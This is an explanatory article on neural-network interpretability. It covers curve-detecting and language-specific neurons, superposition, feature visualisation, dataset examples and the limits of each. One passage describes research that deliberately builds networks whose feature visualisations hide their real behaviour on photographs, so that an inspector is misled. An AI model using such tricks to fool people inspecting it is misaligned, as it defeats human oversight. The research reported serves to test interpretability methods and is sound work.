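# Neurons and features that respond to particular shapes, scripts and languages in vision and language models

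## What it means to say that a unit detects something

An artificial neural network is made of many neurons, each of which turns the numbers it receives into one new number. Researchers have found neurons in trained networks whose output seems to follow one recognisable thing in the input. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a group of neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier from the mid-2010s, that fire when a picture contains a curved line or boundary with a radius of about 60 pixels. Each neuron in the group responds most strongly to curves at a different angle. In *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) found neurons in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model from Meta, that fire mostly on Hindi text.

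Calling these units a curve detector and a Hindi detector is ambiguous, because people have used "detector" in different senses. A neuron can be a detector in one sense but not in another.

### Neurons in image networks

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network. An image enters it as a grid of numbers, and each layer slides a small window over the grid from the previous layer. At every position, a neuron multiplies the numbers inside the window by a fixed set of weights, adds up the results and adds a constant, the bias. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces the sum with zero if it is negative. The result is the neuron's activation at that position, and the neuron "fires" there if its activation is above zero. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay the same for every image.

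Here is a neuron with invented numbers. It has three inputs: an earlier detector for curves at its own angle (weight 0.8), an earlier detector for curves at the opposite angle (weight −1.0) and a line detector (weight 0.3). Its bias is −0.5. On a patch of image where the three inputs have activations of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.0, the sum is

0.8 × 2.0 − 1.0 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1.0 − 0.5 = 0.9,

so the neuron fires with an activation of 0.9. Turn the patch upside down, so that the first two inputs swap values, and the sum becomes 0.4 − 2.0 + 0.3 − 0.5 = −1.8, which the ReLU turns into zero. A real curve neuron adds up many more inputs over a window of positions, but the arithmetic is the same.

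A convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so each set of weights produces a channel, which is a grid with one activation per position. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses "neuron" to mean a single position in that grid. Later work on InceptionV1 usually counts the whole channel as one neuron, because the same weights produce all of its activations. By that count, *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* covers 1,056 neurons.

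A single activation depends on only part of the image, called its receptive field. *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2019) derives the field's size by working backwards from the neuron. If the field is *r* wide in one layer's output, and that layer's window is *k* wide and moves in steps of *s*, then the field is *s* × *r* + (*k* − *s*) wide one layer further back. For example, a neuron might have a window 3 wide that moves in steps of 1, on top of a layer whose window is 3 wide and moves in steps of 2. The neuron's field is then 3 wide in the output of the layer below and 2 × 3 + (3 − 2) = 7 pixels wide in the image. Depth and large steps widen the field quickly, but a neuron with a field wide enough for a whole dog's head may be responding only to the snout.

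### Neurons in language models

A transformer, the kind of network behind current language models, cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and carries a vector of *d* numbers for each one. Every layer contains a feed-forward block, or MLP. Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, write its standard form as

output = act(*x* *W*₁) *W*₂,

where *x* is the token's vector, *W*₁ is a table of weights with 4*d* columns, act is a function similar in spirit to the ReLU, and *W*₂ brings the result back to *d* numbers. A neuron is one column of *W*₁ together with the function that follows it. It gives one activation per token, much as an image neuron gives one per position. The 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2 has about 352,000 such neurons and the 70-billion version about 2.29 million.

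The Llama models use a gated variant, which multiplies each activation by the corresponding entry of a second product, *x* *W*₃, before applying *W*₂. Tang and colleagues count a neuron as active when act(*x* *W*₁) is above zero, regardless of the value of *x* *W*₃. So a neuron can count as active on a token even when the number it passes on is close to zero or negative.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that there is a reason to study single neurons rather than arbitrary combinations of the numbers in a layer. The activation function acts on each neuron separately, which makes training somewhat more likely to align meaningful properties with single neurons. No such function acts on the vector that a transformer passes from layer to layer. One could mix that vector's coordinates and undo the mixing in the next set of weights without changing the model's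 output, so there is no reason to expect any one coordinate to mean something.

### Features, polysemantic neurons and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. This definition is loose, and Elhage and colleagues consider three ways to tighten it. The first counts any function of the input as a feature, which makes "cat plus car" as good a feature as "cat". The second counts only properties that people understand, which excludes any that a network represents but people don't understand. The third, which they use as their working definition, counts properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. They concede that this is slightly circular.

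Olah and colleagues say that features correspond to directions. The activations of a layer's neurons can be treated as the coordinates of a point, with one axis per neuron. A feature may lie along one axis, so that a single neuron represents it, or at an angle to many axes. In the second case, the feature's strength is a weighted sum of many neurons' activations, and no single neuron represents it cleanly.

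Neuron 55 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4e, or 4e:55 for short, responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Feature visualisation, which computes an image to make the neuron fire as strongly as possible, produces whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts as distinct things. This suggests that the neuron isn't detecting some subtle look that cats and cars share. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called polysemantic. Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to dog heads facing left and dog heads facing right, but it isn't polysemantic on that account, because the two are closely related.

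A likely reason for such mixtures is superposition, the storing of more features than there are neurons. Olah and colleagues found an example in InceptionV1. Layer mixed4c has a car neuron, which responds to wheels at the bottom of its receptive field and car windows at the top. The next layer has no comparably pure car neuron and spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs. Later layers can still tell cars and dogs apart as long as the two seldom appear in the same patch of an image.

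Geometry shows why this can work. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a layer with more features than neurons cannot have a separate neuron for each feature. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features, whose directions are 120 degrees apart. When one feature is present at strength 1, a reading along either of the other two directions gives −0.5, and a ReLU removes the error. When two are present at strength 1, each reads at only half its strength. The scheme therefore works best when features are rare enough that they seldom occur together. More dimensions also help, because although a space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, the number of nearly perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*.

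Elhage and colleagues found that small networks can learn such arrangements in training. They gave a network five features of unequal importance and only two dimensions to represent them. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, arranged in opposite pairs. At 90 per cent, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. They say it is very unclear how far this carries over to real networks. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats superposition as a phenomenon related to polysemanticity that may cause some, but not necessarily all, of the polysemantic neurons seen in practice.

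### Six claims inside one word

The researchers who examined InceptionV1's curve neurons most closely, with real photographs and artificial drawings, separate four claims that the word "detector" runs together: causality, generality, purity and family. Two more matter once the question is what the network does with a unit and whether the finding extends beyond one model. (A unit here is any single element under study, whether a neuron or a feature that some other method has extracted.)

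| Claim | What it says of a curve neuron | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | The curve makes it fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves | It stays at zero for a bare curve on a plain background |
| Generality | It fires for curves of many sizes, colours and textures | It fires only for the rims of clocks |
| Purity | Nothing unrelated makes it fire | It also fires for car fronts |
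| Family | Sister neurons respond to the same shape at other angles, and together they cover the full circle | The other angles have no such neurons |
| Use | Later layers draw on its activation, so altering it alters what the network does | Setting it to zero changes no output |
| Recurrence | Separately trained networks contain a counterpart | A comparable network has none |

Causality and use are easy to confuse. Causality is about how the input affects the unit, while use is about how the unit affects the output, so an experiment can establish one without testing the other. Purity is the hardest to prove because it requires showing that the unit responds to nothing else. Even for the curve neurons, Olah and colleagues say only that any other trigger must be rare or weak.

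A hypothetical language neuron shows that one of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose the neuron fires on all text in Devanagari, the usual script for Hindi, and on nothing else. An experimenter tests the model on English, Spanish, Chinese and Hindi, finds that the neuron fires only on Hindi, and labels it a Hindi neuron. The purity claim holds, since only one kind of text makes the neuron fire. The causal claim about Hindi is false, because the neuron would not fire on Hindi in Latin letters and would fire on Marathi, another language written in Devanagari. The claim that the model uses the neuron might also be false, since the model may predict just as well without it if a few hundred other neurons carry the same information.

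Script and language are separate properties, but ordinary text tends to confound them. *The Latin Substrate* (2026) studies Hindi and Arabic because both have romanised forms (written in Latin letters) that arose in everyday use, such as Arabizi for Arabic. When Verma and colleagues romanised Hindi sentences and searched for Hindi neurons again, they found a largely different set. This is strong evidence against treating the original set as neurons for Hindi as such. It doesn't show that each of them tracks the Devanagari script, since a neuron can drop out of the selection and still fire on some romanised text.

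Languages may also share neurons because they share a script. Tang and colleagues found that roughly a quarter of the neurons they had assigned to Chinese and Japanese overlapped, and they thought common characters were the likely reason. They introduced the term "language-specific neuron" for neurons that score low on a measure of how evenly they fire across languages. But as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes, a neuron that several languages share can still count as specific to each of them.

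### The dispute of 2020 and the claims of *Zoom In*

In 2020 researchers disagreed about whether neurons with a clear meaning existed in any interesting sense. Many took them almost for granted. Papers had reported object detectors in networks that classify scenes, and a single neuron that followed the sentiment of product reviews. Others thought such cases had been misread. They doubted different things, and the six claims help to sort these doubts out. Robert Geirhos and colleagues had argued in 2018 that image classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, rely more on texture than on shape. If so, a supposed dog neuron might respond to fur, which is a problem of causality. Also in 2018, Ari Morcos and colleagues had questioned how much single directions matter to a network's performance, which is a problem of use. In 2019 Jonathan Donnelly and Adam Roegiest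 had questioned the usual reading of the sentiment neuron.

Olah and colleagues sided with the believers, on the strength of what they describe as thousands of hours spent on individual neurons. They also thought that part of the quarrel came from a lack of words for the difference between an object detector and a texture detector that correlates closely with the object. Their essay puts forward three claims:

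- Features are the fundamental unit of neural networks. They correspond to directions, and people can study and understand them rigorously.
- Weights connect features into circuits, which people can study and understand in the same way.
- Analogous features and circuits form across models and tasks. This is the claim of universality.

"Zoom In" calls all three of its claims speculative. It models them on the three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, two of which biologists still accept and one of which was badly wrong. For universality, the paper offers only evidence that it calls anecdotal, chiefly a couple of simple kinds of feature found in several image networks.

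The first claim has since held up better for directions than for neurons. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues wrote that neurons in large language models seem to match clean features only rarely. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) studied the original image network again using sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a layer's activations into features. It found that at least some of the neurons that had made no sense on their own contributed to understandable features.

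## Evidence from the images and texts that excite a unit most

The quickest way to guess what a unit responds to is to look at inputs that make it fire strongly. Researchers can compute such an image from scratch, which is called feature visualisation, or search a collection of real images or texts for such inputs, which are called dataset examples.

### Computing an image

Training a network keeps the images fixed and adjusts the weights. Feature visualisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image. It starts from random noise. At each step a program computes the gradient of the unit's activation with respect to the pixels, which gives the amount by which the activation would change if each pixel changed slightly. It then moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the activation:

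new image = old image + *η* × gradient,

where *η* is a small step size.

The neuron with invented numbers in the previous section had weights of 0.8, −1.0 and 0.3. While it fires, raising its first input by 0.1 raises its activation by 0.08, and raising its second input by 0.1 lowers its activation by 0.1. The optimisation therefore raises the first and third inputs and lowers the second. Repeating this calculation back through the earlier layers gives the change for each pixel. The optimisation can target the activation at one position or across a whole channel. *Feature Visualization* mostly uses the whole channel.

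Left to itself, this procedure produces an image full of fine-grained noise that excites the unit but doesn't occur in photographs. Regularisation means adding constraints that steer the optimisation away from such noise. There are three main families:

- Frequency penalties punish differences between neighbouring pixels, or blur the image at each step. They also suppress real edges.
- Transformation robustness shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up.
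- Learned priors restrict the search to images that a second network, trained on real pictures, could produce.

Weak regularisation keeps out things that merely tend to accompany what excites the unit, but the resulting image may have little to do with the unit's ordinary inputs. A learned prior gives the most photographic images, but makes it hard to tell which parts come from the unit and which from the prior.

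A single optimised image may also show only one of several things that excite the unit. To find the others, one can optimise several images at once and add a diversity term, which rewards them for being different. In *Feature Visualization*, the program makes a table *G* for each image. The entry for channels *i* and *j* is the product of their activations, summed over all positions, so the table records which channels fire together. The diversity term is

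*C* = −Σ cos(*G*ₐ, *G*ᵦ), summed over all pairs of different images *a* and *b*,

where cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two tables have the same proportions. The program maximises *C* together with the unit's activation.

Adding a diversity term to the visualisation changed the interpretation of unit 143 in InceptionV1's layer mixed4a. Without the term, the visualisation had two eyes and downward curves, which suggested the top of a dog's head. With it, some of the images had no eyes and one had upward curves, so fur texture became the better guess. Real images that strongly excited the unit broadly confirmed this, including one of a spoon with a colour and texture close to dog fur. Because the term pushes the images to differ, it can also introduce unrelated details, such as eyes.

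### Searching for real examples

Finding dataset examples takes no optimisation. Researchers run the network on a large collection of images or texts, record the unit's activation on each item, sort the items by activation and look at the top of the list. For a language model, the activations also show which tokens to highlight in each text. The examples are real inputs, and those further down the list show what excites the unit moderately.

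Top examples show what correlates with a unit's activation but not what causes it, so researchers can't rely on them alone. Dog eyes usually appear on dog faces, for example, so a set of dog photographs can't show whether a unit responds to the eyes or to the whole face. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) traces many of the method's problems to this reliance on correlation.

### Whether a computed image is causal evidence

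Olah and colleagues argue that feature visualisation provides the missing evidence of what causes a neuron to activate. Optimising an image for one of their curve neurons reliably produces curves, and everything in the image is there because it raised the activation. They then use dataset examples to check how the neuron behaves in practice and whether anything else excites it. They consider the two together quite strong evidence of what a neuron detects, even for one as complex as a dog-head detector.

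The argument does establish that if a computed image makes a unit fire, something in that image is sufficient to make it fire. But its premise is slightly too strong, since regularisation and the diversity term also shape the image. Its conclusion is also about computed images, and extending it to photographs requires assuming that photographs excite the unit in the same way.

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, built networks in which this assumption is false. One example has a unit that responds to feathers in photographs but whose visualisation is a donut. They started with a trained InceptionV1, which had a feather unit and a donut unit in its last layer, and added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the images that arise during feature visualisation. Both units feed into a new one. When the input is a photograph, the classifier's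 output pushes the donut signal below zero, a ReLU removes it, and the new unit copies the feather unit. When the input is a computed image, the feather signal is removed instead, and the new unit copies the donut unit. The optimisation starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph, so it increases only the donut unit's response.

Geirhos and colleagues gave every unit in the last layer such a circuit and assigned each unit the visualisation of a different unit. The network's accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. They also found a method that needs no classifier. Computed images usually produce much larger activations than any photograph, so they added units to a layer of another image network, ResNet-50, with biases so negative that the units stay at zero on all photographs. The visualisations of all 512 units in the layer became nearly identical,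 while the network's accuracy did not change.

Someone has to build these circuits on purpose, and there is no obvious reason why ordinary training would produce them. They are a direct problem for a regulator inspecting a network from a company with something to hide. For ordinary networks, they prove only that a unit's visualisation can fail to match its behaviour on photographs, not how often this happens.

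Geirhos and colleagues computed visualisations for units in the last layer of an unmodified InceptionV1, where each unit stands for a class such as "cat", and fed them back through the network. In every layer, they compared the resulting activations with those from photographs, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the network. In many of these layers, a visualisation of "cat" was no more similar to cat photographs than pictures of flowers or pizza were. The scores rose in the last third. They conclude that feature visualisation does not explain how networks process natural images.

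That seems too broad a conclusion from this test, which covers only the last layer. The curve neurons are in an early layer, so there are fewer steps before them in which the processing of photographs and computed images could diverge. The test also compares all the units in a layer at once. A computed image might contain exactly the eyes and whiskers that excite the cat unit in photographs and still score low because its colours and repeated parts are unlike those of any photograph. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that what computed images show about a unit also holds for photographs.

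Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on what a unit's extremes can reveal about its behaviour elsewhere. Suppose a unit's input is a single number between 0 and 1, and its activation is lowest at 0 and highest at 1. One such unit might stay near its minimum until the input reaches 0.99, while another might be near its maximum from 0.01 onwards. Both have the same visualisation, but at 0.5 one is near its minimum and the other near its maximum. The theorem extends this to realistic inputs. For almost any unit, there is another with the same extremes for which a prediction based on those extremes is no better than guessing the midpoint. This holds even if one knows that the unit belongs to a neural network trained in the usual way. The theorem rules out a guarantee, but most units in real networks may still be regular enough for their extremes to be informative.

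They advise using feature visualisation to explore rather than to confirm, and always combining it with other methods such as dataset examples. Olah and colleagues already combined methods in this way, so the disagreement is mainly about how much the combination proves.

### Whether people can predict a unit from the images

If the images that excite a unit most explain what it does, people who have seen them should be able to predict how it responds to new ones. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested this with channels from InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. Participants saw reference images that strongly excited a channel and others that excited it least. They then chose which of two new photographs strongly excited the channel, so guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time.

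In the first experiment, with ten participants, accuracy was 82 per cent with computed images and 92 per cent with photographs. Without reference images, it was close to chance. When participants answered correctly, they were on average 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment, with 23 participants, the gap was larger when people saw nine images from each extreme, with accuracy of 72 per cent for computed images and 91 per cent for photographs. When they saw only one strongly exciting image, accuracy was about 65 and 73 per cent respectively. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels that researchers had picked out as especially interpretable did only slightly better than random ones.

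Photographs may have had an unfair advantage, because the test images were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that these methods are meant to explain how units behave on natural inputs. This reply is fair if the aim is to predict that behavior. But someone can match dogs with dogs without knowing which part of the dog the unit responds to, and computed images are supposed to help identify that part.

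Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, designed a task to test this. They took a photograph that strongly excited a channel and made two copies, covering a different square of 90 by 90 pixels in each. Covering one square lowered the activation as much as possible, and covering the other lowered it as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that still excited the channel more. There were 323 online workers, each of whom saw one kind of reference image or none. Two of the researchers also did the task.

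The online workers were right 67 per cent of the time with computed images, 66 to 67 per cent with alternatives such as photographs or a mixture of the two, and 60 per cent with no reference images. Always choosing the copy in which the main object is less covered gives about 63 per cent. The two researchers did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the workers, so lack of effort is unlikely to explain the workers' low scores. Computed images therefore gave people a little causal information, but no more than photographs did.

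These are averages, and units differed widely. One channel that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern was fairly easy, but accuracy on most was close to chance or just above it. The squares also had a fixed size, so they could not always neatly cover the decisive part of an image. The result therefore doesn't show that the visualisation of any particular curve neuron is misleading, but it does undermine the assumption that a computed image shows causes of a unit's response that photographs don't.

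Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the task of choosing between two photographs with nine image networks, 767 units and more than 1,900 participants. For all nine networks, participants chose correctly around 80 per cent of the time when the references were photographs, and less often when they were computed images. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1, then almost a decade old.

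### One neuron, several collections of text

Text consists of separate tokens, which researchers can't adjust by small amounts as they can pixels, so they rely more on dataset examples when studying language models. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how misleading these examples can be in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). They ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four collections and ranked the sentences in each collection by how strongly they activated individual neurons.

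Neuron 221 in the last layer seemed easy to interpret at first, but its top examples in each of three datasets would have supported a different confident label. Among questions from the website Quora, the top examples were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In a collection of Wikipedia passages, they were sentences that began with a date and described an event. In a collection of novels, they described people taking something out of a pocket, a coat or a briefcase.

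To find out how common this was, two annotators checked each set of ten sentences for a shared pattern, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of the sets for neurons, against 14 per cent of the sets of random sentences. But both also found one in 82 per cent of the sets for random directions, which are arbitrary weighted combinations of all the neurons. Across the four collections, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

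Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons. The collections occupy different regions of BERT's activation space, so the sentences furthest along a given direction differ in kind from one collection to another. BERT also places similar sentences near one another, so the ten sentences at the edge of a region often have something in common, even if the direction has no particular meaning. Finally, people see patterns that aren't there. One annotator found 0.56 patterns per set and another found 1.6.

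This may not extend to the neurons that other researchers study in language models. The "neurons" here are the 768 coordinates of the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special token at the start of the text. They aren't neurons in a feed-forward block, so the reason given earlier for preferring single neurons to random directions doesn't apply to them. In image networks, by contrast, *Feature Visualization* reports that random directions often seem interpretable, but less often than neurons do.

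Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions in BERT that kept a meaning across collections. They divided the sentences into five groups by a neuron's activation and checked whether the frequency of a word rose or fell steadily from group to group. It did so in all four collections for 1.9 per cent of the pairs of neurons and common words. Chance alone would produce a steady trend in 1.7 per cent of cases in a single collection, and in far fewer across all four. Still, a pattern in the top examples from one collection is weak evidence about what a neuron does elsewhere.

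### Weak activations and automated descriptions

Top examples also leave out most of the inputs on which a unit fires. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on each of 100 German tokens and 1 on each of 10,000 Dutch tokens. Its top twenty examples would all be German, although Dutch tokens account for 10,000 of its total activation of 11,000. The Dutch activations might be important, or they might be interference that superposition produces and later layers remove. We can't tell which from the top examples, because none of them are Dutch.

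This matters more now that language models write many of the descriptions. Testing people on all of InceptionV1's roughly seven thousand units would cost about $25,000 by the 2023 study's estimate, which gives researchers a strong incentive to automate. In 2023, Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 describe the neurons of the smaller GPT-2. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) gives "this neuron activates for military related words" as an example description and lists polysemantic neurons as a further obstacle.

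Later methods, including two described in *Circuit Insights* (2025), have mostly kept the focus on strong activations. The descriptions on Neuronpedia, a public website, derive from the 2023 method, which gives a language model a few top examples with each token's activation rescaled, for instance from 0 to 10. Earlier work had suggested that using more than five or ten examples adds little. The other method, MaxAct\*, draws 15 examples at random from a feature's 1,000 strongest activations. These examples are more varied, but if a feature fires on millions of tokens, they still come only from the extreme end of its activations.

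Two methods from 2026 also start from the texts that activate a neuron most. *ADAG* (2026) prompts a language model to describe what makes a neuron "strongly activate". *NeuronScope* (2026) defines a neuron's behaviour by the texts that produce large activations, then groups these texts and describes each group separately. This should help with polysemantic neurons, but it would not help with the neuron in the example above, because the Dutch texts that activate it would never be included in the grouping.

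*Beyond Top Activations* (2025) notes that Compositional Explanations, an established method for describing neurons in image networks, accounts only for a neuron's highest activations, and that its successor, Clustered Compositional Explanations, was meant to correct this. In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) found that many common measures of a description's quality did not change even after massive changes to the labels marking which inputs contain the concept. A good score on such a measure is therefore little evidence that the description is right, at any level of activation.

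The 2023 experiment with human subjects suggests that people understand a unit's responses less well below its strongest activations. For two of the nine networks, Zimmermann and colleagues made the task harder by replacing the most extreme test photographs with less extreme ones, starting at the 99th percentile of the unit's activations, while keeping the same reference images. Even this first step sharply reduced accuracy, and with computed images as references, accuracy fell almost to chance.

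The activations tapered off smoothly, without a separate peak at the top, which counts against the possibility that the weaker ones belonged to a second behaviour of the unit that the references could not have revealed. Units that were easy to interpret at the extreme did not reliably remain so in the harder version. A clean set of top images is therefore a poor guide to whether a unit's label will hold at weaker activations, so researchers have to check those too. Olah and colleagues did this for the curve neurons and found that the images with moderate activations generally contained imperfect curves or curves at slightly the wrong angle.

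## Evidence from drawn and rotated stimuli: the curve detectors

In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues only summarised their evidence that the curve neurons in InceptionV1 detect curves. Later in 2020, the same six researchers published the full experiments on ten neurons in layer mixed3b. The work took months, although they had expected it to take a week.

The team chose curves partly because they were a modest step beyond what researchers already agreed on. Few people doubted that the first layer of an image network usually contains Gabor filters, which respond to edges at particular angles, but many doubted that there were neurons for ears or faces. Curves are also easy to draw, and the neurons are close enough to the pixels that researchers can trace their inputs back to them. InceptionV1 was trained only to classify photographs, so its curve neurons are a by-product of that training.

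The team ran the labor-intensive experiments on a single neuron, 3b:379. The results for rotated and drawn images cover the whole family, but the detailed evidence about ordinary photographs comes only from this neuron.

### Neuron 3b:379 on ordinary photographs

Before the ReLU, the neuron's weighted sum averages about −200 across ImageNet, well below the level at which the neuron fires, and it fires in 11 per cent of cases. Its positive activations follow an exponential distribution, so each equal step up in activation divides the frequency by the same factor. For example, if activations above 100 were ten times as common as activations above 200, they would be a hundred times as common as activations above 300.

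To avoid relying on top examples, the team looked at random images from every level of activation. The images with the strongest activations contained curves like those in the neuron's feature visualisation. Those with weak activations contained imperfect curves, such as ones that were too flat. Images whose sums were near zero mostly had straight lines or no arcs at all, although some had curves about 45 degrees off. The most negative sums came from curves more than 45 degrees off, so a curve facing the wrong way inhibits the neuron more than having no curve at all.

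Many of the images that excited the neuron most were of clocks. To find out what in each image was responsible, the team multiplied the activation of every neuron in the previous layer by its weight. For the example neuron in the first section, whose numbers are invented, this gives 0.8 × 2.0 = 1.6 from the early curve detector at the same angle, −0.5 from the one at the opposite angle and 0.3 from the line detector. The team then dropped the minus signs, so that inhibiting inputs would also show up, and for each original image computed a new one that excites the earlier neurons in these proportions. The new images showed curves, which suggests that the neuron was responding to the rim of the clock rather than to the clock as a whole.

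This method, a form of attribution, treats the neuron's sum as a linear function of the previous layer. This is slightly inaccurate because, as Olah and colleagues mention, a narrow intermediate step between the two layers has its own ReLU, which the multiplied-out weights leave out.

### Labelling 800 images by hand

One member of the team labelled more than 800 images without seeing how strongly each had activated the neuron. The team had divided the activations into bands 100 wide and drawn the same number of images at random from each. Without this step, the sample would have contained almost no strong activations. There were four labels:

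- Curve: the image has a curve at about the same angle as the neuron's feature visualisation, and it crosses most of the image's width.
- Imperfect curve: there is a similar curve with at least one significant defect, such as an angle that interrupts the arc.
- Opposing curve: the curve is more than 45 degrees off.
- Unrelated: there is no curve.

The labels separated cleanly by activation, with curves at the top. But when the team scaled the results back to how often each activation occurs in ImageNet, the neuron looked much less impressive. Strong activations were so rare that they disappeared from the plot, and most of the images labelled as curves had activated the neuron weakly or not at all. In other words, its recall looked poor. (Recall is the proportion of all curves that the neuron picks out.)

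An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose that someone labels 100,000 patches of image:

| Neuron's response | Patches | Average activation | Patches labelled "curve" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89,000 | 0 | 890 |
| Weak | 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strong | 1,000 | 800 | 950 |

The neuron responds strongly to only 950 of the 2,840 patches labelled as curves, a recall of 33 per cent. But it doesn't fire on 890 of them, and a labelling error on just one in a hundred of all the patches where it doesn't fire could account for all 890. If all 890 are mistakes, recall rises to 49 per cent. The recall figure therefore depends heavily on a small, unknown error rate, which the team gave as one reason for not publishing a precision-recall curve.

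They argued that probability might be the wrong way to weigh activations in any case. The next layer multiplies a neuron's activation by fixed weights, so an activation of 800 has eight times the effect of an activation of 100. The team therefore weighted each activation *a* by its contribution to the expected value,

*a* × *p*(*a*),

where *p*(*a*) is how often it occurs. In the example, the weak activations add up to 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 and the strong ones to 1,000 × 800 = 800,000. If curves have the same average activation as the other patches in their row, they contribute 100,000 + 760,000 = 860,000, which is 48 per cent of the total. They are only 18 per cent of the patches on which the neuron fires.

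If a neuron's positive activations follow an exponential distribution with mean *s*, activations above *t* make up e^(−*t*/*s*) of the occasions on which the neuron fires, but contribute (1 + *t*/*s*) e^(−*t*/*s*) of its expected value. Activations more than three times the mean therefore make up 5 per cent of the occasions and contribute 20 per cent of the expected value. The team considered even the expected-value measure conservative, because some later operations, such as max pooling, keep only the highest activation in a region.

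Measured this way, curves and imperfect curves made up 55 per cent of the expected value of 3b:379. The team thought the rest came from labelling errors and noisy images that made the neuron misfire.

### Whether the other 45 per cent is labelling error

The labeller may have mislabelled some patches. Attribution images showed subtle curves in many of the patches he had not counted as curves. After looking at hundreds of curves, he also began to see after-images and found it hard to tell whether faint curves were real.

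Research on human vision makes this problem plausible. Bell, Gheorghiu and Kingdom (2009) studied the curvature after-effect, in which looking at one curve changes how curved the next one appears. The effect was strongest when both curves had the same orientation and weakened rapidly as the angle between them increased, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of 16 degrees. Someone who spends hours looking for curves at one angle is therefore likely to misperceive those curves. But after-effects could also make him label a curve where there was none, so his errors may not all have counted against the neuron.

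The attribution images are also weaker evidence than they seem. They show whatever excites the neurons in the previous layer, and 3b:379 gets much of its input from early curve detectors. If noise in a photograph of gravel set off a few of those detectors, the attribution image would show a curve in the gravel. A better test would be for a second person to label the same images without seeing the attributions.

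Some of the 45 per cent probably also comes from correct labels. The team's own drawings, described below, show that straight edges and angles make curve neurons fire weakly. An image with a straight edge and no curve belongs under "unrelated", even if the edge activated the neuron. Edges are far more common in photographs than clear curves are, so these weak responses could add up to a substantial part of the expected value. The team did not consider them a separate function of the neuron, since they follow from the way the network detects curves. That seems reasonable, but it means that the 45 per cent is a mixture of missed curves, real responses to similar shapes and noise, in unknown proportions. The labelling is good evidence that strong activations mean curves, but it is much less informative about weak ones.

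### Rotating photographs

A tuning curve is a plot of a unit's activation against one property of the stimulus. The team took photographs that made one of the curve neurons fire, rotated them and recorded how the whole family responded at each angle. Each neuron's tuning curve was a single, roughly bell-shaped bump around its own preferred angle, and as one neuron stopped firing, another started.

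The rotation result is better evidence against the clock hypothesis than the attribution images are, because a neuron that detected clocks at any angle would have kept firing. But rotating a photograph also rotates everything attached to the curve, such as the marks on the clock's dial, so the result can't show that the neuron responds to the curve rather than the marks.

Rotation also tests whether the neurons form a family. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, describe the curve detectors as ten rotated copies of one feature. If the copies were evenly spaced, they would be 36 degrees apart. Rotating the image by 36 degrees would then pass each neuron's activation on to its neighbour, so that activations of 0, 5, 2, 0 in four successive neurons might become 0, 0, 5, 2. This property is called equivariance. In symbols,

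*f*(*g* · *x*) = *g* · *f*(*x*),

where *x* is the image, *f*(*x*) is the list of ten activations, and *g* rotates the image on the left and shifts the list on the right. According to Olah and colleagues, the curve neurons satisfy this at least approximately, and some other families have "holes" where a copy is missing.

Not every unit has a tuning curve with a single peak. *Similarities and differences between stimulus tuning in the inferotemporal visual cortex* (2016) compared units in convolutional networks with neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of the brain's visual system. The brain's neurons often had tuning curves with one roughly bell-shaped peak, while the network units typically had several peaks. These results are only loosely comparable to those for neurons in an early layer, because the tests used whole objects, such as a wire figure and a scooter, and some of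 the units came from near the end of a network.

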